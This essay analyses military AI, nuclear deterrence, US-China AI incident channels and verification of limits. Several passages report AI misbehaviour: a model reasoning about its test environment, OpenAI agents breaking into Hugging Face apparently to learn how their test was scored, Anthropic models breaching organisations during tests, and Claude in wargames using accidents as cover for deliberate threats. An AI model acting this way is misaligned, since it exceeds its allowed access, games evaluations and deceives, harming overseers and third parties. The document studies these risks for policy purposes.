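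METR still judged, from OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend in AI progress, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. A government may need only that kind of judgement to decide whether a rival is close to a dangerous threshold. But METR had the developer's cooperation, which a foreign intelligence agency would lack. METR also found that the model often reasoned about its test environment, so future models might behave differently when they recognise a test. And its tasks measured software skills, which are weak evidence of how well a model would identify a camouflaged tank.

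### What a data centre gives away

The amount of equipment needed for the largest models is the best reason to doubt that military AI is so hard to see. Training one takes enormous numbers of chips, and a foreign government can look for the power lines, water supplies and heat of the buildings that house them. The chips can also be traced to some extent, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce the most advanced ones, and it has few customers. Hickey therefore considers compute the most promising input to monitor.

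These signs can show roughly where a country is building, how fast it is expanding and how large a training run it could attempt. They would be most useful for spotting a bid for superintelligence if success depended on exceptionally large amounts of compute. A government that saw no construction on that scale would then have some reason to worry less.

Data centre construction reveals much less about who uses the chips. Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia and Singapore, where a satellite could photograph the data centre but not identify the tenant. Smuggling also makes purchase records incomplete.

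Observers cannot tell from a data centre's size what its owner uses it for. Suppose that adapting a commercial model to find military targets takes 0.1% of a large data centre's yearly capacity. The whole centre could do the work in about nine hours, or a thousandth of its chips could do it over a year. Either way, the centre's electricity use would look much the same. If engineers found a method that needed half as much compute, the same centre could do twice as much of this work without any visible change.

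Many military AI systems don't need a large data centre. Khlaaf and colleagues criticise President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report models that used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. They argue that compute is a poor guide to ability, because developers have matched the performance of large models with far less compute, and that narrow models can be better at specific military tasks. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which helped select targets in Gaza, are not foundation models. Hickey adds that battlefield equipment often uses older chips because durability matters more than speed.

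AI may help governments see more. Hickey expects models to help analysts combine satellite pictures, infrared readings, radio signals and documents, so an adversary would have to fake all of them consistently. He leaves open whether this will outweigh the false information that models make easier to produce. Better deception would also make the analysts' work harder. The Modern War Institute gives the example of underwater drones that imitate a nuclear submarine.

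The Modern War Institute thinks lasting uncertainty about nuclear forces could lead rivals to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but also make them less willing to strike first. Unintended uncertainty might therefore make a crisis safer but the arms build-up worse. The benefit in a crisis depends on each government doubting that it could find all of its enemy's missile launchers, rather than doubting that its own are still hidden.

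## Crises, machine speed and actions nobody ordered

A government may be cautious in a crisis even if it knows exactly what weapons its rival has, because neither side can be sure of keeping the crisis under control. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). His idea is probably the best theoretical reason to think shared danger can restrain two rivals, but AI weakens several of the conditions it depends on.

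### A risk that neither side fully controls

Schelling observes that when a government says it "may" fight over a small provocation, it admits that it may not, and its rival can guess that it would rather not. The threat is more believable if the government doesn't fully control whether war starts. In a confrontation, both sides put forces on alert and officers act on incomplete reports, so a false alarm or a misread order could start a war that neither leader chose. A rival that understands this knows that aggression raises the risk and backing off lowers it.

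He pictures the brink of war as a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff. Anyone standing on it may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the person roped to him. A moderate risk also gives the threatening government a way out. If it threatens certain war and the rival goes ahead anyway, it must fight or lose credibility. If it instead creates a one-in-twenty risk of war, both sides will probably escape even if the rival goes ahead.

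The right level of risk depends on whether the crisis has begun. A government that wants to stop a rival from starting something can threaten a very large risk, because nothing happens if the rival holds back. Once the risk is running, the rival needs time to comply. Schelling imagines a roulette wheel that spins once a day until the rival gives in, and sets off a war if the wrong number comes up. The chance of war on each spin has to be small, or war might start before the rival could comply.

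*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control over whether to carry it out.

Shared risk can restrain both sides only if their leaders notice it, believe their own behaviour raises or lowers it, and have time to step back. Schelling adds that a government should "keep the enemy guessing" about events it cannot fully control, but not about its own motives. By this reasoning, Washington's silence over Taiwan deters Beijing partly because American forces near the island might be drawn into a war whatever the president wanted.

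### When exchanges take minutes

Software that defends a military network can block connections, isolate computers and, if its owner allows it, attack the machines an intrusion came from. It has to act quickly because the attacker's software does. Two such systems could respond to each other many times before an officer read the first alert.

Suppose leaders need six hours (an invented figure) to understand what is happening and order a halt. Each exchange carries a small chance of setting off something they can no longer stop.

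| Time between exchanges | Exchanges in six hours | Total risk if each carries 0.1% | Total risk if each carries 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Half an hour | 12 | 1.2% | 11% |
| One minute | 360 | 30% | 97% |

Exchanges six hours apart give leaders time to notice the danger and react, but if they come every minute, leaders have already been exposed to most of the danger before they can react. A leader who understood this beforehand might decide not to start, so fast systems could still deter a deliberate attack, but they do not protect against a crisis that begins by mistake. The example probably overstates the danger of ordinary cyber defence, since most exchanges at worst disconnect a computer, and an owner can set the software not to strike back.

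Speed could also affect nuclear weapons indirectly. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the fear that AI will make conventional war so fast that a country loses before its leaders can make a reasoned decision. Leaders who fear this might plan to launch missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, or let local commanders decide whether to launch. Leaders in a hurry are also more likely to rely on intuition than on careful thought.

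Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attacks and carry orders to nuclear forces. Computers in these systems have made dangerous errors even without modern AI. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. An AI system for the same job would have to be trained largely on simulated attacks, because real ones are so rare, and an enemy might deceive or hack it. An officer who had come to trust the system too much, which Horowitz calls automation bias, might not doubt it as Petrov doubted Oko.

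But AI could also give a president more time to think before missiles arrived, if it correctly recognised the launch sooner. Its effect on the time available depends on where a military uses it, because faster weapons leave leaders less time.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders short of time may ask an AI model what to do. Payne, of King's College London, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave when they play the leaders themselves. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, with one model leading each of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself.

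On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and told only that model about the replacement.

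At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Schelling's mechanism requires players to respond to rising danger by giving something up, but these models at most became less violent.

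GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models, but in games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one. Even so, a model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline may give quite different advice to officials who believe they have an hour left.

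Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation escalated both to all-out war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes exploited them. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, since its opponent could not tell the two apart.

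The outcome also depended heavily on the model. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, whereas neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns when GPT-5.2 played itself. It is therefore too general to say that AI advice favours escalation, but Payne's results give no reason to assume that it favours peace.

Payne describes two studies from 2024 with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues found that several earlier models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Researchers are also testing models on proliferation and arms control, as in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

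These games are much better evidence about models than about governments. The models in Payne's games were playing to win and had no voters, allies or families to lose. No humans played the same games for comparison. Real leaders also draw on several advisers and can ignore all of them. Payne's percentages come from few games, and newer models may behave differently. He points out that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. A more immediate danger is that an official acts on false information from a model.

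### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command fed a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a formal report, which went out through the military. Officials called off the operation just before it was due to begin, after looking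 at the intelligence more closely.

CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Four people described the planned operation, according to *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and Beijing might have answered a boarding with a protest. The account of the planned operation is better supported than any claim about what would have followed.

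Human checking worked in this case, though late, because reaching the ship took long enough for officials to have doubts. The danger could not have made China more careful, because Beijing had done nothing to cause it and presumably did not know about it. In Schelling's account, a rival backs off because its own aggression is raising the risk. If the risk comes from a chatbot's mistake about a cargo, the rival has no aggressive action to stop.

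### An intrusion that no government ordered

AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, can also act outside their orders. In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that its main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August report.

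Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The agents in these cases came from American companies, and the US government had not sent them. A victim who traced an intrusion to the computer that launched it would still not have learned what Washington intended.

Deterrence is weaker when victims cannot trace attacks. Suppose a government gains 20 from an intrusion and would lose 60 if the victim retaliated. It holds back only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance of retaliation. If the victim can identify the attacker just 30% of the time, even a firm promise to retaliate against every identified attacker will not deter the government.

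The greatest danger would come from an intrusion into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Suppose that American and Chinese ships are already facing each other near Taiwan when Chinese engineers find an AI agent in the network that carries missile warnings and launch orders. Its commands arrive through rented servers in several countries, and its code resembles an American company's product. It may be spying, it may have escaped from a test, or another country may have disguised it as American. It may also be preparing to cut off China's nuclear forces before an attack.

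At first the Chinese officers put the chance of an attack at 5%. Then the agent moves to a server that relays launch orders. They think an agent preparing an attack would do this 90% of the time, and any other agent 30% of the time. Their estimate of the chance of an attack should rise to about 14%.

They have minutes to respond. Disconnecting the network would remove the agent but might also block their own orders, which is what an attacker would want. Doing nothing might leave them unable to retaliate. They decide to move mobile missiles out of their bases so that a first strike would be less likely to destroy the missiles.

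American satellites detect the missiles moving. If nobody in Washington knows about the agent, the movement looks unprovoked, and the United States raises its own alert. How the Chinese officers interpret that alert now matters more than anything they know about the agent. Suppose they assume a 90% chance of such an alert before a real attack. If they realise that their missile movement would probably have prompted an alert even if Washington planned no attack, say 60% of the time, their estimate of the chance of an attack rises only to about 19%. If they overlook the effect of their own missiles and put that 60% figure at only 10%, their estimate rises to about 59%.

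A call to Washington might not settle the matter. US officials might truthfully say that the government had not sent the agent, but a government planning an attack would say the same. The company responsible might need days to discover that the agent was its own, as OpenAI did. Schelling's warning about motives applies here because China would be unsure what the United States wants and would have no safe way to find out.

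A government could try to exploit this doubt by sending an agent and blaming a company. The real accidents of 2026 would make the excuse more plausible, but each false use would make the next honest explanation harder to believe. A victim could respond by holding governments responsible for every agent launched from their territory, whoever ordered it. That would give Washington and Beijing a strong reason to supervise their companies, but it would also commit the victim to punishing accidents, which is risky if the punishment might start a war.

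Some preparations would make the same intrusion much more dangerous. According to most accounts, Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. With such a system, an agent that corrupted warning data and blocked communications could create both conditions for that transfer. A country whose submarines could safely wait for orders would have far less reason to act within minutes.

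### Why fear of error may hold states back

Horowitz argues that warnings about AI and nuclear war often assume that governments will be careless, but militaries want systems that work, and leaders like to keep control over escalation. AI is hard to test in critical systems, which is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. If an algorithm might start a nuclear war by mistake, officers have an obvious reason to keep it out of launch decisions. Fear of error would then restrain governments before a crisis, when they still have plenty of time.

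He expects this caution to vary as a technology matures. Early enthusiasm can lead people to trust a system too much. Later, after failures, they may trust it too little, even once it has become reliable. Automation bias is therefore most dangerous in the early stage, and much of military AI still seems to be there. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to give the Pentagon's three million personnel advanced AI tools "at all classification levels". According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials told CNN that rapid adoption was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. People who are cautious about launch decisions may still base them on faulty intelligence.

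Nuclear deterrence may also survive most improvements in military AI. To disarm a rival, a country would have to track all of the rival's mobile missile launchers at once, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. Finding submarines would require a vast number of quiet, long-lasting sensors, which depend on better batteries and electronics as well as AI. Drones and targeting software could change a battle near Taiwan without making either country's nuclear forces vulnerable. Horowitz acknowledges, however, that some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on them meant to win a conventional battle could look like the start of a nuclear one.

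His main conclusion is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. He offers this as a theoretical prediction, since militaries have only begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems and there is almost no evidence either way. The argument is convincing about deliberate decisions to automate, but it is less reassuring about a mistaken boarding at sea or an uncontrolled AI agent in a network, because either could happen without a government deciding to do anything dangerous.

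Strategic ambiguity about whether American sensors can find Chinese submarines might give Washington some leverage in peacetime. But a Chinese government that feared losing those submarines would have more reason to speed up its warning systems and let machines or local commanders respond, which would make the United States less safe too.

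## US-China agreements and what their wording leaves open

Washington and Beijing have said several times since 2024 that people should stay in control of the most serious military decisions, but they have not said what control requires. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, meaning wording loose enough that both sides can sign it and each can read it in its own way. Washington decided on its own to leave its intentions over Taiwan unstated, whereas constructive ambiguity requires two governments, and each usually knows that the other reads the text differently.

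### What loose wording buys and costs

Loose wording lets governments reach an agreement sooner. The United States was able to open full relations with China while the two countries still disagreed about Taiwan because it said only that it "acknowledges" Beijing's position on the island.

Ambiguous wording can cause problems later, if events force the parties to decide what they promised. In November 1967 the United Nations Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. Because the English text does not say "the territories", Israel has argued ever since that it means some of them, while Arab governments have argued that it means all of them.

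This example uses invented numbers to show when a vague agreement is worth signing. Suppose the vague agreement is worth 10 units to a government, and holding out for a precise one has a 20% chance of producing an agreement worth 25. Holding out is worth 5 units on average. If a dispute over the vague text would do 30 units of harm, signing is better when the chance of a dispute is below about 17%. If the dispute would break out during a military crisis and the harm would be 100 units, the chance has to be below 5%.

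Vague wording suits promises that will rarely be tested, or whose meaning the parties can dispute without much harm. Promises about military AI fit neither description well, because both armed forces are using more AI and a dispute would most likely begin after something had gone wrong. Still, a government may find it easier to endorse a principle first and add detail later than to start with the detail.

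### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology.

That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most precise thing the two governments have said together about military AI. It covers only that decision, so it leaves both countries free to put more AI into nuclear and related systems. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called it an important point of agreement but saw signs that both were doing so.

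At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China planned new bodies for trade and investment, but they did not agree on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel until September. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry counted an exchange at that month's trade talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

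Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). According to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

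On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

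*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date of the next round of the AI dialogue, a separate event, as 27 November, with He and Bessent leading the two sides. A caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the round as due that month. Whether the two sides met, and what they agreed if they did, is unconfirmed.

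A finance minister and a vice premier who handles trade lead these talks, though the formal portfolio of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department includes AI. Trade officials have the presidents' attention and meet often. But they do not command the forces whose software might fail, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt talks about military AI accidents.

### Two accounts of the same agreement

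In September each government published its own account. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes the American one, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence, which Caixin calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
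| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference may be harmless, because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI. Researchers, however, use the term much more narrowly, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed super intelligence in Shenzhen without defining it.

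A later American administration could take the word "superintelligence" literally. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026 was far from superintelligent, so a similar error might not count as an "SI incident". Beijing would still expect a call under its own version of the text.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ in substance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*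 notes. If Washington accused the PLA of breaking the agreement, Beijing could reply that its account contained no such limits.

Bessent also described the promise in two ways, first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Using those guns would break the broader promise but probably not the narrower one. Neither government has explained what "major" means or how anyone would monitor compliance (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

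### Two weapons under "human control"

A military could use drones to attack missile launchers in at least two ways. In one, software marks a possible launcher in a drone's pictures, and an officer studies each picture for several minutes before approving a strike. In the other, an officer approves a mission in the morning, and two hundred drones then search an area 40 kilometres across for six hours and attack whatever their software identifies as a launcher. Nobody looks at the targets, though the officer can call the drones back.

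| Wording | Officer approves each strike | Officer approves the whole mission |
|---|---|---|
| No major operation starts without a human | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| AI remains under human control | Satisfied | Satisfied, since the officer can recall the drones |
| Humans take part in any military decision | Satisfied | Open to dispute |
| A human approves every target (a stricter rule, for comparison) | Satisfied | Broken |

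If a weapon's software picks the wrong target 5% of the time, it makes ten mistakes in 200 strikes. An officer who reviews each target and catches 80% of the mistakes lets two through, while an officer who approves only the mission lets all ten through. Both governments could field a weapon that requires only mission approval and still say truthfully that a human had launched the operation.

Even requiring an officer to approve each strike may be a weak safeguard. If the officer has a few seconds per picture and catches only 10% of the errors, almost as many get through as with no check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that a human who approves or vetoes a specific strike intervenes far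 too late.

Software that only gives advice raises the same problem. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". The false report about the Chinese ship is an example, since humans took part at every stage, and the Shenzhen understanding would not have forbidden any of it.

Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, therefore wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". He fears that they will otherwise use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. A usable definition might specify what the officer must know about a target, how much time the officer has to decide, how large an area one approval can cover, and whether the officer can still stop the attack. Whether the mission in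 the example passes on the last two points might depend on a number, which governments can negotiate.

A shared definition would clarify what counts as a violation, but it would not make violations easier to detect. An observer who watched 200 drones attack could not tell whether an officer had approved each target. Negotiating the definition would also be awkward, because a military that insisted on an exception would reveal something about how it planned to fight. Each side might also refuse limits that rule out weapons it already has. For these reasons, any definition would probably be modest, and might cover only nuclear forces at first.

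Experts have made slow progress even on vocabulary. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security for unofficial talks, known as Track II. The specialists found that they needed two parallel glossaries, one by each country's experts. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) was published in August 2024, with nine terms added in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Unlike the presidents' statements, parallel glossaries at least show each side where the other's meaning differs.

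### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, both take part in these meetings. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, they published their recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes what each of them wants.

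Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or on strategically important infrastructure. She worries that the victim of an attack no government ordered could mistake it for a deliberate one.

Jiang proposes that the two governments set explicit red lines barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that they also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which an officer could use to say that an AI system's action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

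Sisson's rule governs who may start an attack but doesn't ban the attack itself, so a president could still order an AI-enabled intrusion into Chinese nuclear networks. That would make the rule easier to accept, because neither government would give up a weapon or an option. It would also do less to reassure a country that was attacked, since an intrusion ordered by a human is the more dangerous kind. Banning all cyberattacks on nuclear command would protect both countries better, but each would have to trust the other to stop spying on the systems that worry it most.

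Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Beijing says weapons should remain under human control, but argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. The official incident channel overlaps with the hotline Jiang proposes, but his would connect the two militaries.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

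Erica Lonergan, who doubts that threats can stop a state from developing advanced AI, argues in War on the Rocks for confidence-building measures. She argues that the September agreement is one such measure because it doesn't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power or include any means of enforcement. She thinks these limits make it feasible, since both governments want to win the competition without starting a war by mistake.

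Her main precedents come from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open permanent centres to notify each other of nuclear risks. The United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013, and on 31 October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

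The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing and threatening each other, should act at close quarters. For example, it barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. It did not limit the size of either navy or require either side to reveal what its ships could do.

Under the 1972 agreement, a captain could see whether another ship had aimed its guns and complain about a specific incident. An engineer who finds an AI agent in a military network may not know which country it came from, let alone whether it broke a rule. The closest match for AI would therefore cover systems that people can watch, such as uncrewed boats and aircraft. The two governments could set minimum distances between these systems and crewed ships, and agree on a signal for a drone that has lost contact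 with its operator.

Lonergan admits that such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Talks can also become an end in themselves. But once rivals have agreed on what counts as normal behaviour, a departure from it can serve as an early warning. Russia's announcement is a weaker example of this, because it came a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

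### When nobody answers

The United States and China already have a hotline for military crises. But Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon that Washington called a spy balloon crossed the United States. Beijing had also cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

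Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, attributes the silence to how China's government works. She says junior officers cannot take the initiative with Americans, and nobody wants to speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A new line would have the same problem unless Beijing allowed the person answering it to say something. Beijing could limit that permission to confirming that a message had arrived and that engineers were looking into it, so the officer would not have to wait for the leadership to decide what the message meant.

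The American side has a different weakness, which is that Washington cannot report an accident it does not know about. OpenAI took about a week to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson wants both presidents to be told quickly about anything that involves nuclear command.

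The content of a call matters as much as whether anyone answers it. In the earlier example of an AI agent in China's nuclear network, Chinese officers put the chance of an attack at about 14%. A denial alone from American officials should barely change that estimate. If the Americans instead send a command that shuts the agent down, the estimate should fall to about 3%, because the officers think a government with a runaway agent would manage this 60% of the time and a government preparing an attack would do it 10% of the time.

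If no such help arrives, the estimate rises to about 27% on the same figures. Once two governments have promised to warn each other, silence becomes a bad sign. An incident channel that one side might not answer, or that the other cannot use in time, could therefore make some crises worse than they would be with no channel. Regular test calls would show each side how quickly the other normally responds, making it less likely to mistake slowness for hostility.

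### Explaining accidents while hiding capabilities

These measures would reduce doubt about incidents while keeping each country's capabilities secret. Bessent sees no conflict between these aims. He told CNBC that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. The Incidents at Sea Agreement partly supports him, because the two navies followed its rules while still hiding their weapons. A captain could, for example, signal that his steering had failed without revealing the range of his missiles.

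Explaining an AI accident may require revealing secrets. If an American agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese network, American officials might have to prove it was an accident by handing over records that showed how the agent got in and which flaws it exploited. Chinese engineers would then repair the flaws and learn the method. American officials might decide it was safer to say nothing, especially if US spies were using the same way in. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

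The two governments could agree beforehand on messages that reveal little. A shutdown command reveals less than full records, though it still proves whose agent it was. Companies could also build an identifying mark into the agents they test, so that a victim could recognise them quickly. But an attacker could copy the mark to make an attack look like an accident, and no intelligence service would put such a mark on its own tools.

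A government that deters its rival through fear that a crisis could get out of control, as Schelling describes, might also object to making accidents less dangerous. A reliable way to explain mistakes would reduce that fear and might make leaders a little bolder. The loss of deterrence is probably small, because a rival cannot prevent an accident such as the false cargo report by behaving better. Uncertainty about whether a drone swarm works may make an attacker hesitate, but it is hard to think of a case in which a government gains from having its own accident mistaken for an attack.

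## Proposed limits on military AI and how they would be checked

Hotlines and shared definitions do not limit what either military can build. Under arms control, both governments would accept such limits and let each other check compliance. This checking, called verification, would give each side evidence about what strategic ambiguity leaves in doubt.

### Limits on uses, capabilities and compute

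Some proposals restrict how a military may use AI, regardless of which systems it owns. Jiang's red line against letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons is one example. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the treaty would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict other autonomous weapons.

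Other proposals restrict what a model can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the RAND Corporation, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much their most advanced models would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before releasing the model widely. A military version might test a model's ability to break into nuclear command networks. The two governments would then have to agree on which scores were dangerous, and each test result would show a rival how good the model was.

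A compute cap limits the number of calculations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. The strictest, a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above 10²², and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two of the others set the ban at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. These proposals aim mainly at superintelligence, and much military software would stay below all of the caps.

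### What Washington and Beijing have accepted so far

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to give government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one government can block them.

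A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. They could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did on landmines in 1997, but neither the United States nor China has joined the landmine treaty.

China's position is less clear. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features that define them: they are lethal, work without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover very little. It would then not cover the 200 drones that search for launchers after an officer approves the mission, because the officer can call them back.

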